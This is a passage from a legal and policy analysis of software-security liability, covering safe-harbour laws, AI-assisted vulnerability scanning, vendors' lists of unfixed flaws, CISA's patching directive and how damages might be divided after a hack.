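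Choi (2024), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, doubts that NIST could write firmer standards. Congress asked NIST for uniform federal computing standards in 1965. In the first decade it published 27, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for states and counties. A new standard took three years on average, or five with an industry group. NIST issued 97 more in the next decade, but only seven between 1995 and early 2024. Choi finds that these standards worked best for narrow tasks, above all encryption. NIST's later standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers fit that pattern.

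Choi concludes that there may be no single reasonable standard of care for software, and that a central agency would not make one easier to find. The history supports the first conclusion better than the second, because an agency that can't define good development as a whole might still be able to ban default passwords, a task as narrow as choosing a cipher. Choi's evidence does count against a law that gives immunity to anyone who follows a general NIST framework.

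*Incentives for Improving Software Security* (Lipner, 2024) rejects tort liability and proposes requiring vendors to disclose how they develop software, building on the statements that federal agencies used to require. Disclosure avoids litigation, but the proposal depended on a purchasing rule that the Trump administration has since made optional.

### Requiring an AI scan before release

The 2023 strategy called for a safe harbour that would include new tools for finding vulnerabilities, and AI is now the obvious candidate. A 1932 decision by Hand suggests that a court could expect vendors to scan their code with AI even without a statute. In that case, tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but Hand held that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. On that reasoning, a vendor could not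 defend itself by showing that its rivals don't scan either.

On these figures, scanning is worth the cost, at least for a vendor that can act on the results. With €50m at stake, spending a hypothetical €50,000 a year on scans is justified if it lowers the chance of an attack by a tenth of a percentage point. Scans lower that chance only if the vendor fixes what they find. If checking the reports and releasing the fixes brought the total to €1m, the chance would have to fall by two percentage points, which is still plausible given how likely attacks are today.

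A rule that required only "an AI scan" would be nearly worthless, because a vendor could comply by running an old model on one file for an hour. The rule needs to specify how strong the model must be, how long it must search, whether it must cover open-source components, and how often it must run. A requirement to use a particular model would be outdated within months. A minimum computing budget would last longer, because the same money buys a more thorough search each year. A rule could also require a search at least as thorough as an outside attacker could run with the best publicly available model for a stated sum. The vendor has an advantage in meeting that standard because it has the source code, which the attacker often lacks.

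Another option is for an independent tester to plant flaws in a copy of the program and check how many the vendor's scan finds. Vendors would gain nothing from a token scan, and could choose whichever tools worked best. The tester would have to vary the planted flaws and keep them secret, or vendors would tune their scans to find those and little else.

A vendor shouldn't set the scope of its scans alone, just as it shouldn't define its own risks. AI companies know the most about what the models can do, but they also sell them. Dempsey would have CISA define the floor and the safe harbour, and expects industry to press for weak versions of both. CISA also seems the least bad choice for setting the scope of scans, if it can get technical advice from people with no commercial stake.

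The scan fits better as a condition of the safe harbour than as part of the floor, because a vendor whose code is sound has harmed nobody by not scanning it. But a clean result should not settle a case. Mozilla needed several models as well as older methods to find its bugs in April, and any one of them alone would have missed some.

### What the state safe harbours have achieved

Several states already have safe harbours, but these protect organisations that hold personal data and lose it, such as the dental practice, and not software vendors as such. Most are modelled on a law Ohio passed in 2018, *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* in the Ohio Revised Code. It gives a business an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove, against tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must have a written security programme, follow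 it, and keep it reasonably in line with a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's.

The later laws vary a good deal, as Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) and Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) explain.

| State and starting year | What the business must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Follow a written programme based on a recognised framework | A defence to tort claims |
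| Utah, 2021 | The same, or follow its own reasonable programme | A defence to most claims under Utah law over the breach |
| Connecticut, 2021 | Follow a written programme based on a recognised framework | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent |
| Iowa, 2023 | As in Ohio, and spend at least its probable loss | A defence to tort claims |
| Tennessee, 2024, and Nebraska, 2025 | Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct | No liability in class actions |
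| Texas, 2025 | Have fewer than 250 employees and a programme to suit its size | No punitive damages |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | Use reasonable safeguards and notify victims | No civil penalties, and a defence to suits under the state's breach law |

Iowa's safe harbour law comes closest to Hand's formula but applies it wrongly. Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws that Provide Affirmative Defenses* (2024) explains that a business must spend at least as much on security as its possible damage multiplied by the probability of a breach. Hand's formula instead compares the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents. Under Iowa's rule, the careful company in the two-vendor example, which spends €2m and still faces €2.5m of expected harm, would have to spend another €0.5m to qualify, even if the extra money prevented nothing. Quinn Emanuel expects this requirement to make the law much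 less useful. Because the business calculates its own probable loss, it could also underestimate that loss to reduce the spending required.

Tennessee and Nebraska protect businesses from class actions without requiring a security programme, which gives them no reason to improve their security. A business loses this protection only if it was grossly negligent. Victims can still sue individually, but most have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

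A fast-food franchisee tried to use the Tennessee law in *Haney v. Charter Foods North*. In January 2023 hackers broke into its systems and accessed the records of about 110,000 current and former employees. The law took effect on 21 May 2024, the day after the employees filed their latest complaint, and the company argued that the law barred their class claims. The federal judge granted the company's wider motion to dismiss only in part.

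Neither Crowell & Moring nor Quinn Emanuel names a business that has won a case with the Ohio defence. The law may still be working, because Ohio's legislature expected it to discourage lawsuits, and suits that are never filed leave no record. There is even less evidence on whether such laws improve security. Lawyers predicted that some companies would ignore the incentive because the work was too burdensome, according to Dissent (2021), in *As States Offer Data Breach 'Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive*. Because the states adopted their laws in different years, researchers could compare them, as Romanosky and colleagues did with breach-notification laws. Until somebody does, these laws are useful mainly as examples of how to draft a safe harbour.

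A state that protects careful software customers without making vendors liable could leave the people harmed with nobody to sue. If a dental practice in Ohio qualifies for the state's safe-harbour defence, its patients may be unable to recover from it in tort, and the economic loss rule may stop them from recovering from the software vendor. A vendor that stores the patients' records on its own servers might also qualify for the defence.

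### How safe harbours fail

The frameworks behind the state laws change slowly. Ohio gives a business a year to adopt a revised framework and Connecticut gives it six months, but the revisions themselves come years apart. NIST published versions of its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, 2018 and 2024, so a company could have followed the 2018 version for almost six years while attackers changed their methods.

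The yearly updates that Bambauer and Teplinsky propose would be far better but still too slow. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by well under a year, so before CISA's next revision, criminals could download a model as good as the best one available when CISA last wrote the list. The proposal's emergency power lets CISA add worst practices at any time, but it does not provide for withdrawing immunity from a practice that has stopped working. CISA should be able to do that too, for software versions released after it gives notice.

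An outdated safe harbour can do more harm than having none. Suppose meeting its conditions costs a vendor €0.5m a year and lowers the chance of a mass attack from 20% to 15%. A vendor that meets them pays no damages, so it has no reason to spend another €1.5m on security, which would lower the chance to 5% and avoid another €5m of expected harm. Society is then €3.5m a year worse off than under a negligence rule that worked properly. Bambauer and Teplinsky recognise that a minimum standard can become the most that vendors do. They would set demanding conditions and use public money to reward vendors that go further, for example by rewriting code in a safer language.

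Large vendors might lobby for safe harbour conditions that are expensive to meet but do little for security, because the expense would keep smaller rivals out. Techdirt adds that good practice depends on the program and its users, so a single list of conditions will suit some programs and users badly.

Some safe harbours reward documentation more than security. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a bill in June 2024 because it would have protected businesses for "only substantially complying" with security standards, according to Troutman Pepper's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbors* (2024). West Virginia's governor vetoed another such bill that year, partly because he did not want to shield companies such as TikTok. Tschider (2024), in *Will a Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Raise All Boats?*, proposes private certification backed by public auditors. Bambauer and Teplinsky would at first let vendors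 choose between certifying themselves and paying for outside tests, reasoning that buyers could learn something from the choice. If that didn't work, they would bring in government auditors.

Outside auditors help only if they can fail a client without risking their income. Vendors that chose their own auditors could shop around for a lenient one, as they can under Common Criteria. An agency could instead assign auditors at random and have public auditors repeat a sample of the checks. Insurers might do much the same if they tied audits to a vendor's cover. Cost is the main obstacle. Bambauer and Teplinsky cite the US Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors as a warning that such audits can become expensive and hard to scale.

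A vendor may need a trial to find out whether it has any protection. Ohio's law provides only that a qualifying business is "entitled to an affirmative defense", and The Akron Legal News notes that it doesn't specify what effect the defence has at trial. A court would also need experts and documents to decide whether the programme conformed "reasonably" and whether its scale suited the business.

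One remedy is for the government to approve products before anything goes wrong, as it can under the SAFETY Act, a US law on anti-terrorism technology. According to the Heritage Foundation, the first level of approval sends all claims over a terrorist attack to federal court and bars punitive damages. Makers of certified products are also presumed immune. A vendor with such a certificate could ask a judge to dismiss a case before either side had paid for much evidence.

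That works well for a machine that stays the same for years. Firefox changes every week, so an approval would have to cover the way Mozilla tests and releases its code, with spot checks on individual versions. The protection should be a presumption that the victim can rebut, which Bambauer and Teplinsky list as an alternative to full immunity. A patient could rebut it by showing that the program contained a banned flaw, or that the vendor had not done what it certified. Vendors would have less certainty than under full immunity, but a certificate would not protect a version the auditors would have rejected.

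## Handling flaws a vendor knows about and has not fixed

A vendor that scans its code with a strong AI model, as a safe harbour might require, will often find more flaws than its engineers can fix before the next release. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, gives an early sign of the scale. Claude Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in important open-source software, and by 22 May 2026 only 97 had a confirmed fix. The gap is partly due to reporting delays, since Anthropic calls its own pace of disclosure relatively slow and many maintainers had presumably not yet heard about their flaws. A vendor that scans its own code learns of all the flaws found at once, so if it still releases on schedule, it will have a written record of those it left unfixed.

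Before scanning became cheap, unfixed flaws were usually ones nobody had found. Sistany argues that a flaw the vendor has recorded exposes customers to the same attack as an undiscovered one, but puts the vendor in a different legal position because someone has decided to ship it.

### Measuring what ships unfixed

Sistany proposes to measure these decisions by release coverage, the number of flaws fixed before a product ships divided by the number identified. A flaw counts as identified once staff have confirmed it, removed duplicates and tied it to that release. Otherwise a vendor that ran five overlapping scanners would score worse than one that ran a single scanner well. A flaw counts as fixed only if it is gone from the product, not if a workaround makes it harder to exploit. No vendor-side figures exist yet.

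Suppose a vendor confirms 100 flaws in its program and fixes 60, so its release coverage is 60%. It has probably removed less than 60% of the risk, because engineers tend to fix the easy flaws first. The harder ones are often architectural, meaning they lie in how the program's parts fit together. If a booking program's server trusts every computer on the office network, for example, the vendor may have to rewrite both ends of the connection. Such a flaw is also more useful to an attacker, because it exposes everything that relies on the connection. If 80 of the 100 flaws are ordinary and the other 20 are architectural and four times as dangerous, the total risk equals that of 160 ordinary flaws, so fixing 60 ordinary ones removes only about 38% of it.

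Sistany concedes that the pattern has exceptions, such as a memory error in code that reads files from strangers, which is usually cheap to fix and very valuable to attackers. He claims only that the remaining flaws tend to be architectural, and he offers no data on how strong that tendency is.

AI can also write fixes, and research systems now produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. But those flaws are easy cases because they come with a known trigger and a set of tests. Sistany thinks most of the cost comes after the patch is written, from checking that it breaks nothing, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to install it. He knows of no published breakdown of repair costs that would settle the question. If he is right, postponing a fix also makes it more expensive, since most of these costs arise only after the product ships.

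A vendor can easily manipulate the ratio. In the example, it could skip scanning an old module in which it would have found 30 of the 100 flaws and fixed ten of those 30.

| | Full scan | Narrow scan |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws confirmed | 100 | 70 |
| Flaws fixed | 60 | 50 |
| Release coverage | 60% | 71% |
| Known flaws left in the product | 40 | 20 |
| All flaws left in the product | 40 | 50 |

Release coverage has risen by 11 points, but the product has ten more flaws. Sistany would therefore require vendors to report the scan's scope and settings next to the ratio, so that a buyer could see that the old module had dropped out of the scan. This works only if the vendor describes its scan honestly.

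### What a written list proves

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the vendor could have foreseen the harm. A dated entry in the vendor's own bug tracker, with a severity rating and a decision to postpone the fix, is strong evidence of this. The entry might also help an American customer escape a liability cap, because shipping a flaw rated critical looks more like gross negligence than missing a subtle one.

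A good record can also protect the vendor. Under Hand's formula, a vendor can reasonably postpone a €200,000 repair that would prevent only €10,000 of expected harm a year over the product's remaining five years. It can defend that choice far more easily if it recorded this calculation at the time.

A vendor's list of unfixed flaws is itself a danger, because anyone who steals it gets flaws that the vendor's staff have already found, confirmed and rated. A thief who steals source code still has to search it for flaws. Sistany notes that companies typically keep the listed flaws in the same system as every other bug report, under the same access controls.

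### Duties that start with an attack

A vendor can usually keep its list of known, unfixed flaws private, since the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using. Sistany attributes this limit to what regulators can observe. Outsiders can see an attack or a disrupted service, but they would have to inspect the company to see what its engineers recorded in an issue tracker.

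From December 2027 the Act will also ban the sale of products with known exploitable flaws, so the vendor's duty to repair will depend partly on what it knows. Sistany describes the Act's rules on handling flaws as duties to have a process, which understates the ban. But he is right that no authority will see the list when the product ships. An inspector would have to ask for it and trust that it was complete.

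A compliance specialist told Sistany that the deadline might still encourage early repairs, since a vendor that fixes a flaw before criminals find it never has to report it. He accepts that this affects which flaws a vendor fixes first, but not how many its engineers can fix. This incentive also favours fixing the shallow flaws that outsiders are most likely to find. As AI models get better at finding architectural flaws too, that bias should shrink, but the vendor would then be under pressure to fix everything at once with the same staff.

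### Why a vendor might stop looking

Sistany objects to the obvious reform, requiring vendors to report or repair every serious flaw as soon as they know of it, because it would discourage them from looking, since the easiest way to comply is to find fewer flaws. He draws the objection from Eric Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which examined whether the search for flaws was doing any measurable good. Rescorla studied public records of flaws in widely used programs, and in four of them, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no clear decline in the rate of new discoveries. The rate would be expected to fall if the supply of flaws were running out.

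Rescorla also worked out when publishing a flaw and its fix reduces harm. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw, *A* the cost of attacks while only they know of it, and *B* the cost of attacks after publication on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Publishing costs *B* for certain, and keeping quiet costs *p*(*A* + *B*) on average. Publishing is therefore better only if *p* is greater than *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*). If *A* is €1m and *B* is €4m, *p* has to exceed 80%.

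AI makes rediscovery more likely, which favours publishing, but it also lets attackers turn published fixes into attacks sooner, which raises *B* and counts against publishing. If a flaw exists only in an unreleased version, fixing it before release avoids Rescorla's trade-off, because no customer is running that version yet. This is a good reason to measure coverage before release.

Even without a special reporting duty, a vendor can face higher liability if it looks for more flaws. Suppose each flaw left in the example product causes €10,000 of expected harm a year, and victims win 90% of cases over flaws the vendor had recorded but only 20% over flaws it never found. After a full scan, the vendor expects to pay €360,000 a year for the 40 known flaws that remain. After the narrow scan, it expects to pay €240,000, made up of €180,000 for 20 known flaws and €60,000 for 30 unknown ones. The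 narrow scan therefore saves the vendor €120,000 a year, while its customers suffer €100,000 more harm.

The vendor's saving from the narrow scan disappears if victims win more than 60% of the cases over flaws that a proper scan would have found. Victims could win that often if courts treated a failure to scan as negligent in itself. Under strict liability, victims might win 90% of all cases, and the vendor would then pay €360,000 in damages with the full scan and €450,000 with the narrow one.

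### The American directive that starts with discovery

One US rule does attach a repair deadline to internal knowledge. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to fix flaws in the systems they run. CISA (2026) said the aim was to repair high-risk flaws rapidly and put off the rest. The directive asks four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine?
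- Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV)?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

The answers produce 16 combinations, which Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a security company, groups under five deadlines:

| Deadline | An example |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a check for intruders | The flaw is in KEV and gives total control |
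| Three days | The flaw is not in KEV, but outsiders can reach the machine, automate the attack and take total control |
| 14 days | The flaw is in KEV, but gives partial control and attackers can't automate it |
| 60 days | The flaw is not in KEV and outsiders can't reach the machine, but attackers could automate the attack and gain partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

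Flaws in the lowest tier have no fixed deadline. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the agency fixes them at the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. A flaw moves to a higher tier if CISA adds it to KEV and to a lower one if the agency takes the machine off the internet.

At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Vendors sometimes need more than three days to write a patch, so an agency might have to disconnect a system it depends on, according to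 Cybersecurity Dive.

Sistany thinks CISA is right to set priorities, since agencies would ignore an order to patch everything promptly. But he objects that three of CISA's four questions are in effect about how likely someone else is to find or use the flaw. A deep architectural flaw on an internal system therefore gets the lowest priority, and attackers can read the directive and guess where such flaws remain.

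The deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. Each starts when CISA lists the flaw in KEV or when the agency's own scan finds it and the result reaches a central dashboard, whichever comes first. An agency could delay its deadlines by scanning less, but CISA would probably notice. CISA's *Improving Asset Visibility and Vulnerability Detection on Federal Networks*, a directive from October 2022, already requires agencies to start scanning every machine they find at least every 14 days and to begin sending the results to the dashboard automatically within 72 hours. Agencies must also send their scanning logs, which let CISA measure how often and how completely they scan. If CISA asks for an extra scan, they must start it within 72 hours.

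This independent record makes it possible for the duty to work, and Sistany points out that CISA required the reporting first and added the deadlines later. But detecting a missed deadline does not ensure a penalty. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that an earlier directive on KEV flaws did not penalise agencies for missing its deadlines.

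The method is hard to apply to vendors. An agency's scanner mostly compares installed software with public lists of known flaws, so CISA knows roughly what a thorough scan should find. A vendor searching its own code is looking for flaws that aren't on any list. Scanning logs would show that the vendor had searched, but only a second search could show how thorough the first one was.

### Reaching the vendors

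The directive binds agencies, not the companies that sell to them. But it directs agencies to review their contracts, and Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) predicts that the new requirements will appear in them.

Cloud vendors already face similar requirements under FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for certifying cloud services. Its rules on flaws are compulsory from 7 December, and it will revoke the certificates of companies that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires vendors to search for flaws continually and to treat a failure in the search process as a flaw itself. It only recommends repair times, which run from 12 hours to 192 days. *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires vendors to report at least monthly. They must mark as "accepted" any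 flaw that they will not repair or make harmless within 192 days of evaluating it, and explain why.

Sistany wrote that no independent record of a vendor's findings reaches any authority. FedRAMP's rules come close to providing one, but the vendor writes the reports itself. The rules could also help test Sistany's theory, which predicts that vendors under such rules will report fewer discoveries. A drop in reported discoveries would be hard to interpret, however, because vendors that fix more flaws also have fewer left to find.

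There are at least four ways to extend such duties beyond federal suppliers.

| Method | What it rewards | How a vendor could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside auditor checks the list and repeats part of the scan | Searching thoroughly | Hiring a lenient auditor |
| The scanner deposits each result with a third party, who releases it only to a court or regulator | Keeping an honest record | Scanning less |
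| Buyers demand release coverage and the scope of the scan | Good figures, and good security if the buyer checks them | Narrowing the scan, or selling to buyers who don't ask |
| The law protects vendors from claims over flaws they find and fix in time | Looking, and fixing whatever is quick to fix | Delaying the moment a finding counts as confirmed |

Of these measures, only the audit can show that a vendor searched poorly for flaws. Audits have also become cheaper, since an auditor can run a current model on a sample of the code and compare the results with the vendor's list. Escrow, the deposit of results with a third party, stops a vendor from deleting an embarrassing entry after an attack. Depositing only a cryptographic fingerprint of each list would be safer. This short code changes if anyone alters the list but doesn't reveal its contents, so a thief who broke into the archive would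 learn nothing about the flaws. The vendor would have to keep the original list.

Procurement terms need no new law, and Sistany considers them the fastest method. But buyers should not set a minimum ratio, because a vendor just below it could pass by leaving a module out of the scan.

Protection from liability changes the vendor's sums directly. Suppose that after shipping, the vendor in the example fixes three-quarters of its known flaws within three months, and customers install the fixes at once. Its expected damages over the first year would be:

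| Rule | Full scan | Narrow scan |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | €157,500 | €138,750 |
| No liability for flaws fixed within three months | €90,000 | €105,000 |
| The same, and victims win 60% of cases over flaws the vendor missed | €90,000 | €225,000 |

The protection alone makes the full scan the better choice by only €15,000, which would hardly pay for the extra repairs. If the vendor also faces a real chance of losing in court over flaws it failed to look for, the difference is €135,000. But customers harmed by the protected flaws during the three months would get no compensation.

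A single deadline would suit few flaws. Three months is ample time to remove a hard-coded password but may be too short to redesign a server that trusts the whole office network, so a vendor under a single deadline would still leave architectural flaws until last. The law could allow more time for those flaws if the vendor limits the danger in the meantime and files a dated repair plan with the auditor. Very short deadlines are also risky because they leave less time for testing, and an inadequately tested CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024.

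The deadline should run from the day the scanner or an outside researcher reports the flaw. If it ran from the day the vendor confirmed the report, a vendor could gain months by leaving reports unread. FedRAMP's recommended repair times, for example, run from the vendor's own evaluation.

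## Proving the cause and limiting the damages

A vendor's list of unfixed flaws may prove that it was careless, but a hacked customer also has to prove that the carelessness caused its loss. Other people usually contributed to that loss too.

Suppose the dental practice's booking program contains a database from another company. The supplier publishes a fix for a serious flaw in the database on 1 March. The vendor releases an update containing the fix on 21 March, and the practice installs it 30 days later, on 20 April. On 15 April a criminal breaks in with an exploit that an AI model wrote, and the practice loses $200,000, as before. The police never find the criminal. Suppose also that a new law has removed the licence's liability cap and the economic loss rule, either of which could otherwise defeat most of the claim.

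### Whether care would have stopped the attack

The practice normally has to show that care would more likely than not have prevented its loss. In the two-vendor example, the careless vendor suffers a mass attack in 20% of years and the careful one in 5%, so care would have prevented about 15 of every 20 attacks, or 75%. Before exploits became cheap, the chances were 2% and 1%, so care would have prevented exactly half the attacks and the practice's claim would narrowly have failed. Cheap exploits therefore make cause easier to prove, but only while care still prevents most attacks. If the chances were 20% and 19%, care would have prevented one attack in 20, and on those odds a claim would fail.

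This test is all or nothing. Some American courts instead award part of the loss to patients whose doctors reduced their chance of recovery. The same approach here would give victims 75% of their losses. The careless vendor would then expect to pay €7.5m a year, which equals the harm that care would have avoided.

General odds matter less when an expert can test the actual program. The expert could use an AI model available at the time to scan the version the vendor shipped, without telling the model where to look. If the scan found the flaw in eight runs out of ten, the vendor could hardly argue that the flaw was undiscoverable. The practice would still have to show that the criminal used this flaw and not a stolen password, and a small practice may not keep the logs to prove it.

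### The criminal's part

The vendor will argue that the criminal caused the loss. American courts call a later act a superseding cause if it is independent and unexpected enough to relieve the earlier wrongdoer of liability. The leading case on when a crime does not relieve the earlier wrongdoer is *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue*. The landlord knew of a series of assaults in the building's common areas and stopped employing a doorman, and the court held the landlord liable for a later assault on a tenant. Musser stresses that the court tied the landlord's duty to what the landlord knew. In a case against Wal-Mart, Louisiana's highest court used a sliding scale, under which a business must hire guards only if crime is highly foreseeable but may have to take cheaper precautions when the risk is lower.

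A vendor whose unfixed flaw appears in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is in much the same position as that landlord. The Louisiana balancing test matters more for the maker of a little-known program, because even a fairly low risk could justify requiring automatic updates, which cost the vendor little.

Product cases are less helpful to victims. Courts have refused to hold manufacturers liable for bullets used in a mass shooting, fertiliser that terrorists made into a bomb, and Tylenol capsules that somebody poisoned. Insecure software differs because the flaw is already there when the vendor sells it. But Goldberg and Zipursky showed in 2009 that courts still resist blaming one party for making another's wrongdoing possible. A statute should therefore settle the question, as the EU did by keeping the manufacturer fully liable when a hacker exploits a defect.

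### When 30 days is too long

If the criminal had needed 59 days to write the exploit, the same time that passed between Microsoft's patch and the WannaCry attack, it would have been ready on 29 April. The practice had patched nine days earlier, so taking 30 days to patch would have been careful enough. A model can have the exploit ready on 2 March, which makes the date of the attack crucial.

| Attack | State of the fix | Who could have prevented it |
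|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The supplier has published it, but the vendor has not shipped it | The vendor, by shipping sooner |
| 23 March | The practice has had it for two days | The vendor, by installing it automatically |
| 15 April | The practice has had it for 25 days | The practice, or the vendor by installing it automatically |

Under comparative fault, a court reduces the victim's damages by the victim's share of the blame. Many states allow no recovery once that share reaches or passes half, and a few allow none if the victim was at fault at all. But a delay in installing a fix counts only if it contributed to the harm. If the attack had come on 10 March, the practice's later delay would have been irrelevant. If it had come on 23 March, the practice could have done little to prevent it, since few small businesses can install every fix within two days.

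The attack on 15 April is harder to judge. If an urgent visit from a technician costs $500, Hand's formula justifies it when it lowers the chance of a $200,000 loss by at least a quarter of a percentage point. But a practice with 40 such fixes a year would spend $20,000, and the visits would have to lower its yearly risk by at least ten percentage points. Verizon reported a median of 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers are using, so 30 days is faster than most organisations manage. That helps the practice but doesn't settle the matter, because Hand's decision about the tugs also means that customers can be negligent even when most of them are just as slow.

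Some customers have good reasons to refuse a fix. Intel once repaired a flaw in its processors with a patch that slowed some devices by up to half. Musser leaves open whether a customer that rejected that patch and was then hacked should lose its claim. The answer should depend on how much the fix would have burdened the customer. Delta had turned off automatic updates, and CrowdStrike's faulty update makes it hard to call that decision careless.

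The best argument for shifting blame to vendors is that one vendor can protect thousands of customers at once by making updates automatic. A vendor that could blame its customers for every delay would have less reason to automate them. But a hospital decides when to restart its own servers, and customers can keep backups or take a vulnerable machine offline. If vendors always paid in full, customers who patched promptly would subsidise the others through higher prices. The study of small-aircraft pilots suggests that people take less care when somebody else pays.

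A workable rule would count a customer's delay in installing a fix only from the day the vendor told the customer about it. The delay would not count at all if the vendor could have safely installed the fix itself and chose not to. Customers who turned off automatic updates would have to give a reason, and large customers with their own security staff would get less time than a small business such as a dental practice.

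### Dividing the bill

Suppose a jury gives the criminal 50% of the blame, the vendor 25%, the database supplier 10%, the practice 10% and the AI company 5%. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint liability, the practice can collect the full 90% from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Many American states have abolished or narrowed joint liability.

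| Rule | Practice recovers | Vendor's final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Several liability, with the blame divided as if the criminal did not exist | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint liability | $180,000 | $150,000, if the supplier and AI company repay their shares |

Under ordinary several liability, the vendor bears 25% of the loss, just above the 20% at which care becomes cheaper than carelessness under negligence. If more than one victim in five never sued, carelessness would again be cheaper. The other two rules leave a much wider margin.

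The American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of US law, makes a defendant that failed to guard against a specific crime jointly liable for the criminal's share. Vendors can fairly object that this would charge them 75% of the loss for 25% of the blame, but somebody has to bear the missing criminal's share, and the practice is less at fault than the vendor. If a volunteer had written the database, the vendor should bear the volunteer's share too, since it chose the component.

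The AI company's 5% is the least certain figure. The company could argue that the criminal would have used another model, since no provider refused to help Epoch AI's researchers. But if every AI company could avoid liability this way, none would have a legal reason to add safeguards.

### Limiting the duty to customers

Most American proposals would make vendors liable only when an attacker exploits a vulnerability. Musser objects that ordinary bugs can do the same damage. These proposals would expose Linkos to liability over NotPetya but not CrowdStrike over its 2024 outage. The distinction is also unclear, because some bugs become vulnerabilities only when somebody works out how to exploit them.

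A rule like this could also encourage vendors to rush out fixes. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's draft bill gave vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability once they knew of it. Suppose that on day 89 a vendor has a barely tested fix that would cause an expected €500,000 in losses from crashes, while testing for another month would add an expected €200,000 in losses from hacking. Customers would be better off waiting, but a vendor liable only for hacking would release the fix.

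Musser would extend liability to both bugs and vulnerabilities but limit who can sue. He compares software development to professions such as law, where clients can't judge the quality of the work and the professional can't promise a result. The malpractice exception to the economic loss rule already covers a professional's clients but rarely outsiders. Under this model, a vendor would owe professional care to its customers and to a few others it knew would rely on the software. Open-source volunteers would not owe this duty because they have no customers.

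Patients whose records leaked could not sue the vendor if only the hacked business had that right. Musser replies that this rule would preserve most of the deterrent, because the business's own costs far exceed those of any one person. That works for the dental practice, which could recover from the vendor the $80,000 of its loss that went to notifying patients and settling their claims. It works less well if a state safe harbour protects the practice from those claims, because the vendor would then not pay for the patients' losses.

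Professional standards create another problem because courts presume that a profession's usual practice is reasonable, and juries can reject it only in exceptional cases. If most vendors didn't scan their code with AI, that presumption would protect them, but Hand's reasoning about the tugs would not. Musser also concedes that programmers have no licensing system and that most work for companies, while malpractice claims normally target individuals. He offers the model as a better starting point than product liability, but not as a complete scheme.

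### When one flaw reaches every customer

Even if only customers can sue, one mistake could bankrupt a vendor. *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) explains why this risk is greater for software than for most products. Every customer runs the same code, so one attack can harm them all at once, and the financial losses spread to people who never bought the program. Many software markets also have only a few dominant firms. Four companies have more than half the market for software that protects individual computers, and CrowdStrike alone has 20%. Bankrupting one of them would leave its customers less secure.

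New York's highest court faced a similar problem when a tenant who fell on dark stairs during a blackout sued the electricity company, Con Edison. The court held that the company owed a duty of care only to the customers it had contracted to supply, such as the landlord.

The main objection to limiting damages, as Musser notes, is that a vendor that cannot charge enough to cover the harm it causes may be selling something that does more harm than good. This is a good reason not to protect vendors that are careless year after year. It is a weaker reason not to protect a vendor that has made one mistake, because the damages could be far out of proportion to the fault.

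The Solarium Commission's bill would have capped damages at 15% of a vendor's yearly revenue. Musser points out that, as written, the cap seems to apply to each lawsuit, not to all of them together. If 425 large companies used the program and each sued separately, the total could reach 6,375% of yearly revenue. A cap on the total would avoid that, but plaintiffs would race to court because the first few winners could use up all the money.

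Suppose a mass attack costs 10,000 customers €5,000 each, or €50m in total, and the careless vendor has yearly revenue of €20m. The bill allowed claims for financial loss only above $75,000, so none of these customers could have sued for that loss alone. Without that threshold, capping total damages at 15% of the vendor's yearly revenue would leave €3m for them. That could repay the first 600 customers to win in full and leave the other 9,400 with nothing, or it could pay €300 to each of the 10,000.

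The other remedy in this example is a fixed sum set by statute, which a customer can claim without proving how much it lost. This avoids the problem in the Accellion case, where the judge let victims sue as a class only for token damages. The table uses the two-vendor example's 20% yearly chance of attack, and taking care still costs €2m a year.

| Remedy | Vendor pays after an attack | Average per customer | Vendor's expected yearly cost |
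|---|---|---|---|
| Total capped at 15% of revenue | €3m | €300 | €0.6m |
| Fixed sum of €1,500, paid to everybody | €15m | €1,500 | €3m |
| Fixed sum of €1,500, claimed by one customer in ten | €1.5m | €150 | €0.3m |

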